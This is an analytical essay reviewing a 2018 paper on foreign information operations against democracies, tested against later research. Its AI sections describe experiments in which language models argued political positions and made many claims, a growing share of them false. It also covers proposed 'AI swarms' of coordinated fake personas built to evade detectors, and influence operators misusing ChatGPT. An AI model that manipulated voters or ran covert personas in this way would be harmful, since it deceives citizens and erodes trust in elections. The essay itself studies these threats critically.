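# Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted on whether democracy can survive the information age

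## The paper's question and its case that open societies are exposed

*Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?* (2018) is a short policy paper by Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted about governments that use the internet to meddle in the politics of democracies, and about how the United States should defend itself. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published it in October 2018. Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official, was co-director of the centre at the time and headed its Defending Digital Democracy project. Mansted worked at the National Security College of the Australian National University and held a fellowship at Belfer. They had adapted the paper from an article for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American forum on foreign policy and security, which included a version in its 2019 book *Technology and National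 Security* under the title *Can Democracy Survive the Information Age?*

Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election prompted the paper. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts whose operators posed as Americans, posted about divisive subjects such as race and gun control, and bought advertisements. Russian hackers also stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and the emails appeared online in the months before the vote. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Kremlin wanted to hurt Clinton and help Donald Trump.

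Rosenbach and Mansted ask a narrower question than their title suggests. They call democracy resilient and expect that "few, if any, democracies will crumble". They fear that information attacks will make democracies worse at governing and protecting themselves, and that people will stop trusting democracy as a system. They are more alarmed in their closing line, where they write that the "integrity, and legitimacy" of American government may depend on finding a strategy. Their argument is strong enough to support the narrower claim, but that claim is also harder to check, since anyone can see a cancelled election, while trust in government rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to Russia.

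The paper's argument assumes that democracy depends on what Rosenbach and Mansted call a compact, in which citizens have access to reliable information and can use it to take part in the decisions of governments, civic bodies and companies. Voters who believe a forged story lack reliable information, and those who have the facts still lose much of their ability to take part if they cannot tell which voices in a debate belong to real fellow citizens. The people who built the internet largely assumed that it would strengthen the compact. In 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's attempts to censor the internet were "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall", but China went on to build what Rosenbach and Mansted consider the most sophisticated national censorship system in history.

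The compact is a little flattering as a description of the past. In *Network Propaganda*, a large study of American political media, Benkler, Faris and Roberts (2018) note that a partisan press that hurled accusations at the other side was normal in nineteenth-century America, and that journalists adopted detachment and balance as professional norms only around 1900. They still think a democracy needs some common way of telling the plausible from the absurd. That is a weaker condition than reliable information for everyone, and probably the one the rest of the paper's argument requires.

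### What counts as an information operation

Rosenbach and Mansted define an information operation, in a footnote, as a state or group's use of information, above all online, to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp" the way a country makes its decisions. They took the four verbs from an American military manual and dropped its focus on military operations already under way.

Several terms overlap with "information operation". Propaganda is one-sided persuasion, and a government can aim it at its own people, as authoritarian governments have long done. Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads on purpose, whereas "information operation" refers to how material is used. A cyberattack targets computers, by stealing data or shutting down a website, and becomes part of an information operation when someone publishes the stolen data to sway public opinion.

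Stolen but genuine emails show why the authors wanted a broader term than disinformation. Their definition does not require the information to be false, so it covers the leaks of 2016 and the emails that hackers took from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and released in 2017. But these cases fit awkwardly with the compact, because a true leak adds reliable information, and newspapers publish leaked documents for that reason. If such a leak harms a democracy, the harm must come from the theft, the selection and timing, or the leaker's hidden identity, and the authors do not say which.

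Domestic campaigns are harder to classify. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used Google Analytics to study what moved voters and to shape what they saw when they searched to verify claims from the debates. Read literally, the footnote covers this, because the campaign used information to influence decisions within a state. Rosenbach and Mansted clearly don't mean to include it, since the operator they have in mind is always a foreign adversary, but then the distinction rests mostly on nationality. Reason (2023) made this complaint about the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that tracks Russian messaging, saying that it treats misguided opinions as part of democracy when Americans voice them but as undermining democracy when Russians do.

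It would be better to draw the line at concealment. Someone who thinks a post written in St Petersburg comes from a fellow Texan has misjudged who is speaking, and so how much weight to give the speaker. Under this test, openly Russian speech would be acceptable, but a domestic campaign that hides behind invented people would not. Rosenbach and Mansted lean this way when they propose that platforms disclose paid political advertising and label bots (accounts run by software), but they want labels only for bots under foreign control.

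### Four weaknesses

Rosenbach and Mansted compare information operations with China's island building in the South China Sea and with the unmarked Russian soldiers who appeared in Ukraine in 2014. Each lets a state get something it wants without provoking a serious American response. Rosenbach and Mansted argue that adversaries are bold because they see a technologically advanced democracy as a "glass house" whose information environment (the media, platforms and rules through which people receive and exchange information) is easy to attack. The authors give four reasons.

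Rosenbach and Mansted argue that democracies have weak means of telling fact from fiction. Democracies protect free speech, and on social media any person or bot can join the public debate in real time, so an adversary can try to influence millions of citizens without using diplomacy or war. The institutions that used to supply agreed facts have not adapted to largely unmediated platforms and round-the-clock news. Authoritarian states control the press and censor the internet, and many use national firewalls to block outside information. Rosenbach and Mansted cite no survey or experiment here. Their description is fair, but it includes the further claim that an adversary "can change a democracy's behavior" by these means.

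Elections are long and run through the media. Rosenbach and Mansted write that American campaigns give an adversary "a luxurious amount of time" to plan, test and adapt an operation, while authoritarian leaders face no genuine election that anyone could disrupt. They cite Obama's and Trump's campaigns to show how much data and social media now matter. Their footnoted source on Obama is a Google case study that credits digital marketing and analytics with "much of the winning margin" in 2012. The case study is closer to an advertisement than to evidence, because Google sells those services.

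Technology firms pursue profit, and the authors argue that Facebook and Twitter gathered enormous amounts of data and learned to steer what people think and choose without any matching sense of public duty. Later in the paper, they explain that platforms tune their algorithms for clicks and views, that controversial material attracts more of both, and that Russian operators supplied it. China, by contrast, ties its technology industry to national security, reads domestic communications at will, forbids online anonymity and can order a website or an account shut down immediately.

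The best documented of the four weaknesses is that the government cannot oversee or coordinate the information environment. Russia had signalled a more aggressive political posture since at least 2013, and had tried many of its tools on Ukraine's presidential election in 2014. Researchers had reported similar methods in the Syrian civil war as early as 2012. Google and Facebook had both advertised their power to influence voters, and Russian operatives were at work inside the United States by 2014. Researchers, officials and companies each knew some of this, but nobody put it together. Rosenbach and Mansted offer no authoritarian contrast on this point, and it is not obvious that they could, since Soviet agencies were also poor at sharing what they knew.

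Two of the four weaknesses, the length of campaigns and the failure to coordinate, are features of the United States. A country with short campaigns and a trusted public broadcaster is much less exposed. Benkler, Faris and Roberts suggest that high trust in public media helped keep Russian propaganda at the margins of Germany's 2017 election. If so, the vulnerability depends more on particular institutions than on democracy itself.

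### From exposure to effect

If all four premises are true, a foreign state can reach American voters cheaply and with little risk. The premises don't establish whether reaching voters changes anything, and in 2018 there was very little data on that.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) made the most careful attempt at an answer in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their account names, so the researchers could collect about 1.2 billion posts from everyone the respondents followed and pick out those from accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign state operations. The researchers could then test whether people with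 more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views or votes more than others did.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds, but 1 percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent for nearly all. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured the candidate it supported.

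The researchers compared each person's answers before and after on eight policy issues, ideology, and how far apart the two candidates stood. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in these answers. Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, they also tested how large an effect they could exclude. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out anything above a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a useful bound but not an especially tight one.

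Their central estimate is that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that interval is just above Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But the interval describes Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, and the same gain among them would add less than 0.2 points across the whole electorate. Clinton would also have needed more states than Wisconsin to win the election.

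The study cannot establish cause because users were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user read. They looked only at Twitter, which leaves out the stolen emails and Facebook, where the company estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years. I would be surprised if better data showed that the fake Twitter accounts had a large effect, but I would not say the same of the emails.

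The hacked emails could have influenced even voters who never saw a Russian post, by giving reporters something to write about. In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that Russian hackers and trolls helped elect Trump. A Democracy Journal review of *Cyberwar* and *Network Propaganda* noted that both books accept Russia's active role in the election but differ beyond that. The effect of the news coverage is hard to isolate. In a September 2016 Gallup poll, "emails" was the word Americans most associated with Clinton, but she had also spent the campaign answering questions about her private email server, which had nothing to do with Russia.

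A study of votes would also miss damage to trust. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which fed doubts about Trump's legitimacy and perhaps made later claims of voter fraud easier to believe. They did not measure this. If they are right, alarm about information operations helps the adversary, which is a problem for any paper written to raise that alarm.

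According to Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026), a classified assessment found no sign that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the election. Matishak's anonymous sources added that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant and favoured Trump. Officials use "interference" to mean tampering with election systems or votes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made this distinction in Matishak's later report, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026), saying he saw neither the capability nor the intent for interference, but a "pretty robust influence environment". If the assessment uses the word as Himes does, it leaves open whether the influence campaigns, which Rosenbach and Mansted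 call information operations, changed anyone's mind.

### Falsehood from inside

Benkler and colleagues raise a different objection, that the paper misidentifies the source of the problem. They mapped how about four million political stories from the election and Trump's first year in office linked to one another and spread on Twitter and Facebook. Audiences on the left and in the centre followed a wide range of outlets and kept returning to those with professional fact-checking standards. Audiences on the right stayed with right-wing outlets, which competed on loyalty and suffered little for being wrong. Both sides used Facebook and Twitter at similar rates, so the platforms alone cannot explain the difference.

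In *Blame Fox not Facebook for fake news*, a 2018 interview with The Monkey Cage, Benkler pointed to Fox News as the main carrier of widespread conspiracy theories. More than five times as many Trump supporters named Fox as their primary news source as named Facebook. Benkler's best example is the false story linking the murder of Seth Rich, a Democratic Party employee, to the leaked emails. Fringe and pro-Russian sites pushed the story in July 2016, but it spread widely only after Fox revived it a year later.

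Rosenbach and Mansted could answer that the Rich story shows how a foreign operation exploits a democracy's weak points, since Russia's friends helped to plant it and an American network carried it. That is fair, but if the planting fails without the network, then catching foreign accounts removes the smaller part of the problem, and American outlets can invent such stories without help. Benkler and colleagues have shown who carried the falsehoods and who paid attention, but not how much any of this changed beliefs or votes.

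In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier explain the same asymmetry between regimes differently. They treat a political system as an information system that an attacker can probe. They separate common political knowledge, which nearly everyone in a society accepts, from contested political knowledge, about which people disagree. A democracy needs agreement that votes count, and on how elections work, who the parties are, and what they stand for. It can leave open who will govern next, and it benefits from arguments over policy. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, and is safer when nobody knows how many others dislike the regime or who might join an opposition.

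So the same technique can have opposite effects in autocracies and democracies. Farrell and Schneier argue in their summary, *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), that a flood of fake voices stabilizes an autocracy by making every alternative look doubtful, but harms a democracy by making people doubt the system they share. Open communication strengthens democracies and destabilizes autocracies. Tunisia's government, for example, had kept its citizens from learning how many others hated it, until Facebook let them find out.

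Rosenbach and Mansted argue that a democracy is exposed because it does not control what its citizens read. Farrell and Schneier argue that it is exposed at particular points, and that a lie about tariffs matters far less than a lie about the vote count. Farrell and Schneier's account fits the evidence from 2016 better because it predicts harm to confidence in elections even where no votes change. But they have not tested their model with measurements, and in a later piece, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, they call their first account "necessarily limited".

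Farrell and Schneier also want democracies to treat an insider's attack on common political knowledge as just as threatening as a foreign one. In a televised address in July 2026, Trump described American elections as "vulnerable to being rigged and stolen", and ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) reported that the documents he cited cast doubt on some of his claims. Under Farrell and Schneier's model, that speech is the same kind of attack as a Russian campaign to discredit the vote. Rosenbach and Mansted's strategy relies on deterring foreign governments, so it offers no response to such a speech.

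## What artificial intelligence was expected to add

Rosenbach and Mansted regard the Russian campaign of 2016 as a prototype. People wrote its posts, simple software helped spread them, and platforms could catch most of that software because it behaved in predictable, "bot-like" ways. In the second part of their paper, they predict that artificial intelligence will make these operations larger, more effective and harder to detect.

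Rosenbach and Mansted call abundant data the "primary driver" of progress in AI. They argue that AI will help defenders, for instance by training filters to recognize propaganda, but will help attackers more in the short term. They also say that frontier research is expensive, but that breakthroughs will spread "quickly and widely" to hostile states and non-state groups. They write that an adversary would use AI to personalize messages, run campaigns without staff, and forge audio and video.

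The 2018 paper gives few dates for its predictions. In *The Geopolitics of Information*, a May 2019 essay for the Belfer Center, Rosenbach and Mansted gave one. They wrote that within five years, or by May 2024, automation and AI would let propagandists run mass influence campaigns "on auto-pilot", aim them at the most vulnerable people and improve the messages from live feedback.

### Messages fitted to one person

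In Rosenbach and Mansted's account of personalization, an adversary first builds, buys or steals profiles of nearly every citizen. Machine learning fills the gaps by inferring personality, religious and political beliefs, and even mood. The adversary then picks the people who are easiest to influence and sends each one a message that plays on their particular needs and weaknesses. Few people see any one message, and only briefly, so outsiders struggle to notice or answer it.

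Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test of the last step, in three experiments later published in the journal Science. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain, who rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it by text with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups. To test personalization, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included age, gender, ideology and party.

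Personal data made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and every method of personalization added less than one point. Other changes increased persuasiveness far more. The figures below come from different models and baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
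| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| For open models, a second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |

The models persuaded mostly by making many claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims.

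The low figure for personal data is less surprising given that people state their objections within a few turns, even when the model starts with no information about them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that micro-targeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, even though a profile might be more useful for one-off messages, which don't let a campaign learn from replies.

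Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues in a 2025 paper in Nature. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Scientific American reported that they ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put the effect of about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot at 3.9 points among likely Trump voters. This shift, measured on a 100-point preference scale, is about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

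Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Here too, policy facts persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which a covert operator would hide. Nobody knows whether knowing this made them easier or harder to persuade.

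A defender of Rosenbach and Mansted can reply that age and party reveal little about a person, and that the two writers had more intimate data in mind. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise argues that personalization needs personality traits or moral values to work. As some evidence for this, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with the British experiments and attributes the difference partly to different ways of personalizing. However, some of Matz's results are readers' own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can rate a message highly without changing their minds.

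Inferred profiles also contain mistakes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of charity appeals, found that a message tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than a generic one. An adversary who guesses at millions of people's beliefs will misjudge many of them, and each mistake reduces an already small gain.

Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for choosing what to say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing models to use facts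 worked best for changing opinions but was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

That last result changes how the 2016 evidence can be read. Eady and colleagues found that Russian posts went mostly to strong Republicans. This seems less wasteful if the aim is to get sympathizers to turn out, donate or march than if it is to convert people, and stolen data could supply a list of sympathizers. However, signing a petition is a small act, and the participants were being paid to take the survey.

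How long the effects last matters as much as their size. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set models against professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive, even after the debaters had practised against them, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator would therefore need to reach people close to the vote, or keep talking to them.

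### Which data, and who can use it

Rosenbach and Mansted support their claim about data with examples from business, such as Netflix's recommendations and the billions of tagged photographs Facebook used to train its facial recognition software. In 2019 they went further, writing that developers no longer needed a "technical wunderkind" to write a good learning algorithm and that they needed, above all, large amounts of good data.

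The persuasion experiments are evidence against the strong form of that claim. The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in post-training, when a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a mass of text. Changing the method at that stage increased persuasiveness more than the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would. Data still mattered, since a second model used to pick the most persuasive reply had learned from 56,283 conversations in which people reported their opinions. But the researchers got those conversations by paying survey participants. They did not need data from fitness trackers, smart cars or a breach of government files, the kinds that worry Rosenbach and Mansted in their 2018 paper.

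The evidence better supports the claim that capability would spread. The same technique raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Anyone can download a model of this size, and its developer can't see what they do with it. A group with modest resources could therefore have a persuasive chatbot, though it would still have to find people willing to talk to the chatbot.

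### Campaigns without staff

A troll farm needs roughly twice as many writers to produce twice as many posts. Rosenbach and Mansted point out that software removes this constraint. An AI system may be expensive to build, but once it exists, running one more fake persona or approaching one more citizen costs almost nothing. They also expect such bots to experiment and learn from the results, so that an adversary can eventually set the goal and leave the daily work to machines.

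China's paid commenters show how much artificial intelligence could save on writing text. Rosenbach and Mansted say that government operatives post an estimated 488 million comments a year, a figure the press reported in 2016. In their published article, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts put the figure at about 448 million. They extrapolated in stages to the whole country from 43,757 such posts in the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office, so both figures are estimates.

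Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 50 tokens each, 448 million posts come to 22.4 billion tokens. If a small model costs $1 per million tokens, a year's posts would cost $22,400, or $24,400 using the older figure of 488 million. A realistic operation would also have the model read instructions and the discussion before each reply. Reading 1,000 tokens each time at the same price would add $448,000. The total would still be under half a million dollars, which any government could afford.

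The calculation leaves out nearly everything else the operator would need. Posting about 1.2 million times a day would take more than 120,000 accounts if each posted ten times daily. On a foreign platform, each account needs a login, a plausible history and some way of escaping detection. It also needs readers, which a language model cannot supply.

The Chinese government produced these posts without AI, so its case does not show that a shortage of writers held propaganda back either. King and colleagues found that the posts hardly ever argued with anyone. Most cheered for China or its revolutionary history, apparently to distract people from events that might lead to protest. Rosenbach and Mansted similarly say that the commenters "drown out negative stories", but posts written for a domestic audience are poor evidence about persuading foreigners. Cheap AI-written text probably matters most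 to groups that could never have hired a troll farm.

Learning from feedback is a more serious change, and the British experiments show that it can work. The second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. But it had learned from stated opinions, while an operator on a social network usually sees only likes, clicks and replies. A system that learns from those will get better at attracting attention, but may not become much more persuasive.

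In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to groups of AI personas. The article, which Science published in 2026, defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and work across platforms. Such agents could join a community months in advance, vary their slang and posting times, and then appear to agree with one another independently. Detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour across accounts would struggle to identify them.

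People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so a few thousand fake people might shift opinion without making a good argument. One-to-one chatbot experiments do not test this effect. The danger resembles the flood of fake voices that Farrell and Schneier worry about, and it would damage the compact directly. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and much of their argument is about what swarms could do.

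The campaigns that OpenAI has exposed in 2026 look more like routine office work done with better software. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, tidy spreadsheets and produce code for logging in to several platforms. The operators also used it to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, noted that this campaign relied on a credible-looking front and used no dramatic deepfakes or viral bot army.

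An earlier case involved Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user also had it edit status reports on a wider effort that OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Since the effort had managers to report to and used so many resources, its marginal cost had not fallen to zero.

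On this evidence, the auto-pilot prediction was too early. Propagandists do not yet appear to run such a system, though the parts to build one now exist. The evidence is also skewed towards operators who use OpenAI's products and get caught. OpenAI would have no such record of a competent group running an open model on its own computers.

The same cases complicate the authors' claim that attackers gain more than defenders at first. AI helped these operators write and translate faster, but using an American company's chatbot exposed their drafts and internal reports to investigators. Investigators keep that advantage only while operators choose such services. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* says that the Chinese effort continued with other tools after the refusals. Nobody has measured the overall balance between attack and defence,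 so their claim remains a reasonable guess.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the general case against alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that mass persuasion is hard, that extra content competes for the same limited attention, and that personalization helps only a little. Later evidence has weakened the first point, because models can now beat expert human persuaders and get people to sign petitions, at least when participants are paid to have the conversation. The point about personalization has held up well, and the point about attention is still the strongest objection to the forecast. Hackenburg and his co-authors raise it themselves, since their typical 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

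### Forged audio and video

In 2018 software could already imitate a voice from recordings, and Rosenbach and Mansted reported expert predictions that convincing fake video was years or even months away. They thought altered versions of real recordings would be more insidious than complete inventions. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron feared that if anyone could forge a video, people might stop believing real ones. A guilty politician could then dismiss a real recording as fake, a benefit Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend.

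Rosenbach and Mansted were "more sanguine" about the loss of trust. They expected audio and video to acquire certificates, as websites had. Blockchains, which are shared records that are hard to alter, might be used to prove that the certificates were genuine. They thought forgers would have an advantage until then, and that even afterwards a fake could do harm in an international crisis, when news travels fast and leaders have little time to check.

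Something like their certificates now exists. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. Some cameras and AI image generators attach them. But these credentials are less useful than website certificates. Browsers automatically warn users when a site's certificate is missing, and the warning is useful because nearly every legitimate site has one. Most genuine photographs and videos have no credentials, so a missing credential doesn't show that a file is fake. A screenshot or a careless upload can also remove them. Even when a file has credentials, they can't show whether its caption is true or the event was staged.

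The best evidence on the liar's dividend partly supports Rosenbach and Mansted. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician's response. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when the report was in writing, and helped the politician more than apologizing or staying silent. It mostly failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

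So people still treated video as strong evidence, and the false denial worked best against text, which anyone could fabricate long before AI. But the experiments predate today's video generators. If viewers come to see video the way they see text, the same denial may start to work against recordings too. Content credentials would then help only if people had already learned to expect them. Some operators may not mind being exposed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an attacker can gain when a fake is discovered, because the discovery gives people a reason to doubt the next thing they see.

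## Authoritarian weakness and the threat to strike back

Rosenbach and Mansted doubted that technology alone could protect democracies from AI-driven propaganda. They made the threat of retaliation the "linchpin" of their strategy because they thought authoritarian governments have more to fear from information than democracies do. They argued this from an "authoritarian information paradox," in which tight control of information lets a regime attack others at little risk now but makes it brittle in the long run.

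### The paradox

Authoritarian governments fear the internet because it brings in outside news and helps people organize. Rosenbach and Mansted quote a 2017 Chinese warning that a party that "cannot traverse the hurdle represented by the Internet" cannot stay in power. They attribute it to China's Cybersecurity Strategy, but their footnote leads to a translated article that staff of China's internet regulator wrote for the Communist Party's theory journal. The article is good evidence of what officials believe, if not of formal policy.

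These governments also see foreign ideas as an attack. Vladimir Putin has called the internet a "CIA project", and Xi Jinping has described competition between major powers as a rivalry "for the power of discourse". Rosenbach and Mansted take such remarks seriously. They say that democratic governments generally do not run information operations to undermine their rivals, but that Western companies and civil society groups do promote liberal principles, and that regimes feel the pressure even when it does not come from a government.

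Censorship shields an authoritarian regime from retaliation in kind, which gives it a "degree of impunity" abroad. But a democracy has many independent bodies that spread trusted information and debunk lies, while a regime depends on one centralized system, where even a small breach could threaten its rule. So the regime attacks abroad to suppress liberal ideas and discredit other kinds of government. Rosenbach and Mansted expect most international norms against such attacks to fail, presumably because no government will give up what it regards as self-defence. They suggest that in the long run authoritarian states may be "the real glass houses", more vulnerable to information attacks than democracies are.

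Authoritarian governments' fear of uncensored information is easy to document, but their brittleness is much less certain. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools to bypass China's firewall. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. Their knowledge and opinions changed only when the researchers also temporarily encouraged them to visit foreign news sites. Giving people a way around the firewall may therefore have little effect if few of them want to read what it blocks.

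King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated harsh criticism of officials but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets. In November 2022, videos of protests against Covid restrictions spread faster than censors could remove them. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the Party stayed in power. Embarrassing facts seem to threaten regimes less than people learning that others are ready to protest, as Farrell and Schneier's model would predict. This makes an effective counterattack difficult, because a foreign agency can leak facts much more easily than it can create a real protest.

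### China as the next attacker

Rosenbach and Mansted warn against preparing only for another Russian campaign. They note that researchers had increasingly linked China to false stories meant to stir unrest and distrust of democracy in Taiwan. Chinese hackers had also attacked Japanese, Philippine and Vietnamese websites or systems during territorial disputes, and had broken into political networks before elections in Taiwan and Cambodia. Rosenbach and Mansted could not tell whether the hackers were only gathering intelligence or preparing something more.

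Their main example of the paradox is the 2015 attack on GitHub, an American website where programmers share code, including tools for evading Chinese censorship. The attackers intercepted some web traffic entering China and inserted code that made visitors' browsers flood GitHub with requests. Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that named the attack system the "Great Cannon", described it as separate from the Great Firewall, though housed alongside it, whereas Rosenbach and Mansted describe it as the firewall repurposed as a weapon. The attack fits their claim that China will act abroad to protect censorship at home, but the attackers were trying to block a website, not to persuade anyone.

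Rosenbach and Mansted called it "increasingly conceivable" that China would use information operations directly against the United States or other Western democracies. This was confirmed within months, when Good Morning America reported that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, had said after the November 2018 midterms that Russia, China and Iran had all conducted "influence activities and messaging campaigns" aimed at the United States. That phrase is broad enough to include open propaganda, such as the supplement that the state-owned *China Daily* bought in an Iowa newspaper that September.

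Later findings are more specific. In 2020, most intelligence analysts concluded that China had considered trying to influence the presidential election but had not done so. The *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, notes a minority view that China may have run modest influence operations. In 2022, according to Fortune (2023), intelligence officials found that China had tried to influence a few races involving both parties, focusing on candidates with anti-China views, and had covertly denigrated a senator. Matishak reported that Beijing targeted specific races again in 2024. According to Jim Himes, the classified assessment that Congress received in October 2026 found that China was again making "targeted" efforts, while Russia was spreading every kind of message it could.

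So Rosenbach and Mansted were right about the direction. But these operations have been smaller than Russia's, and they look more like attempts to punish Beijing's critics than to discredit American democracy. China has run larger operations outside elections. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese network, which had attracted very little real engagement.

### The threat of a counterattack

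A regime whose control is brittle should worry more about a believable threat to break that control than about another round of sanctions. Rosenbach and Mansted therefore want the president and other senior leaders to declare that information attacks or cyberattacks on the United States and its allies will bring a response. The response could use any tool of foreign policy, but it "should always include some aspect of an incisive information operation". They particularly want China to know that attacking democracies would put its core interests at risk.

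Rosenbach and Mansted concede in footnote 42 that the United States "is currently not organized and lacks important capability for this mission". They propose a joint task force that would combine the skills and legal powers of the CIA, the National Security Agency, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Department of Homeland Security. A president who announced the policy before building that force would be bluffing.

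The paradox gives a reason to doubt the policy, because if regimes attack in the belief that they are under attack, an American counterattack proves them right. Rosenbach and Mansted could answer that Putin held this belief anyway, so the United States has little to lose by striking back, and that a successful threat never has to be carried out. But deterrence also requires the regime to expect relief if it stops. Washington can halt its own operations, but not the work of companies and civil society groups, which the regime, on Rosenbach and Mansted's own account, already counts as an attack.

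Small attacks are also hard to deter by threatening to strike back. A threat deters when the chance of a response, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. If an attacker uses a few hundred fake accounts, the chance of prompt detection is modest and a proportionate response would be mild. Nobody would believe a threat to break China's censorship system over them. Rosenbach and Mansted say that adversaries choose these methods because they don't provoke a serious American response.

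Washington could instead respond to many small operations collectively, or disrupt them continually without expecting the attacker to stop. Cyber Command adopted the second approach in 2018 and called it "persistent engagement". It may be the more realistic policy, but it works by obstructing the attacker, so it doesn't depend on the paradox being true.

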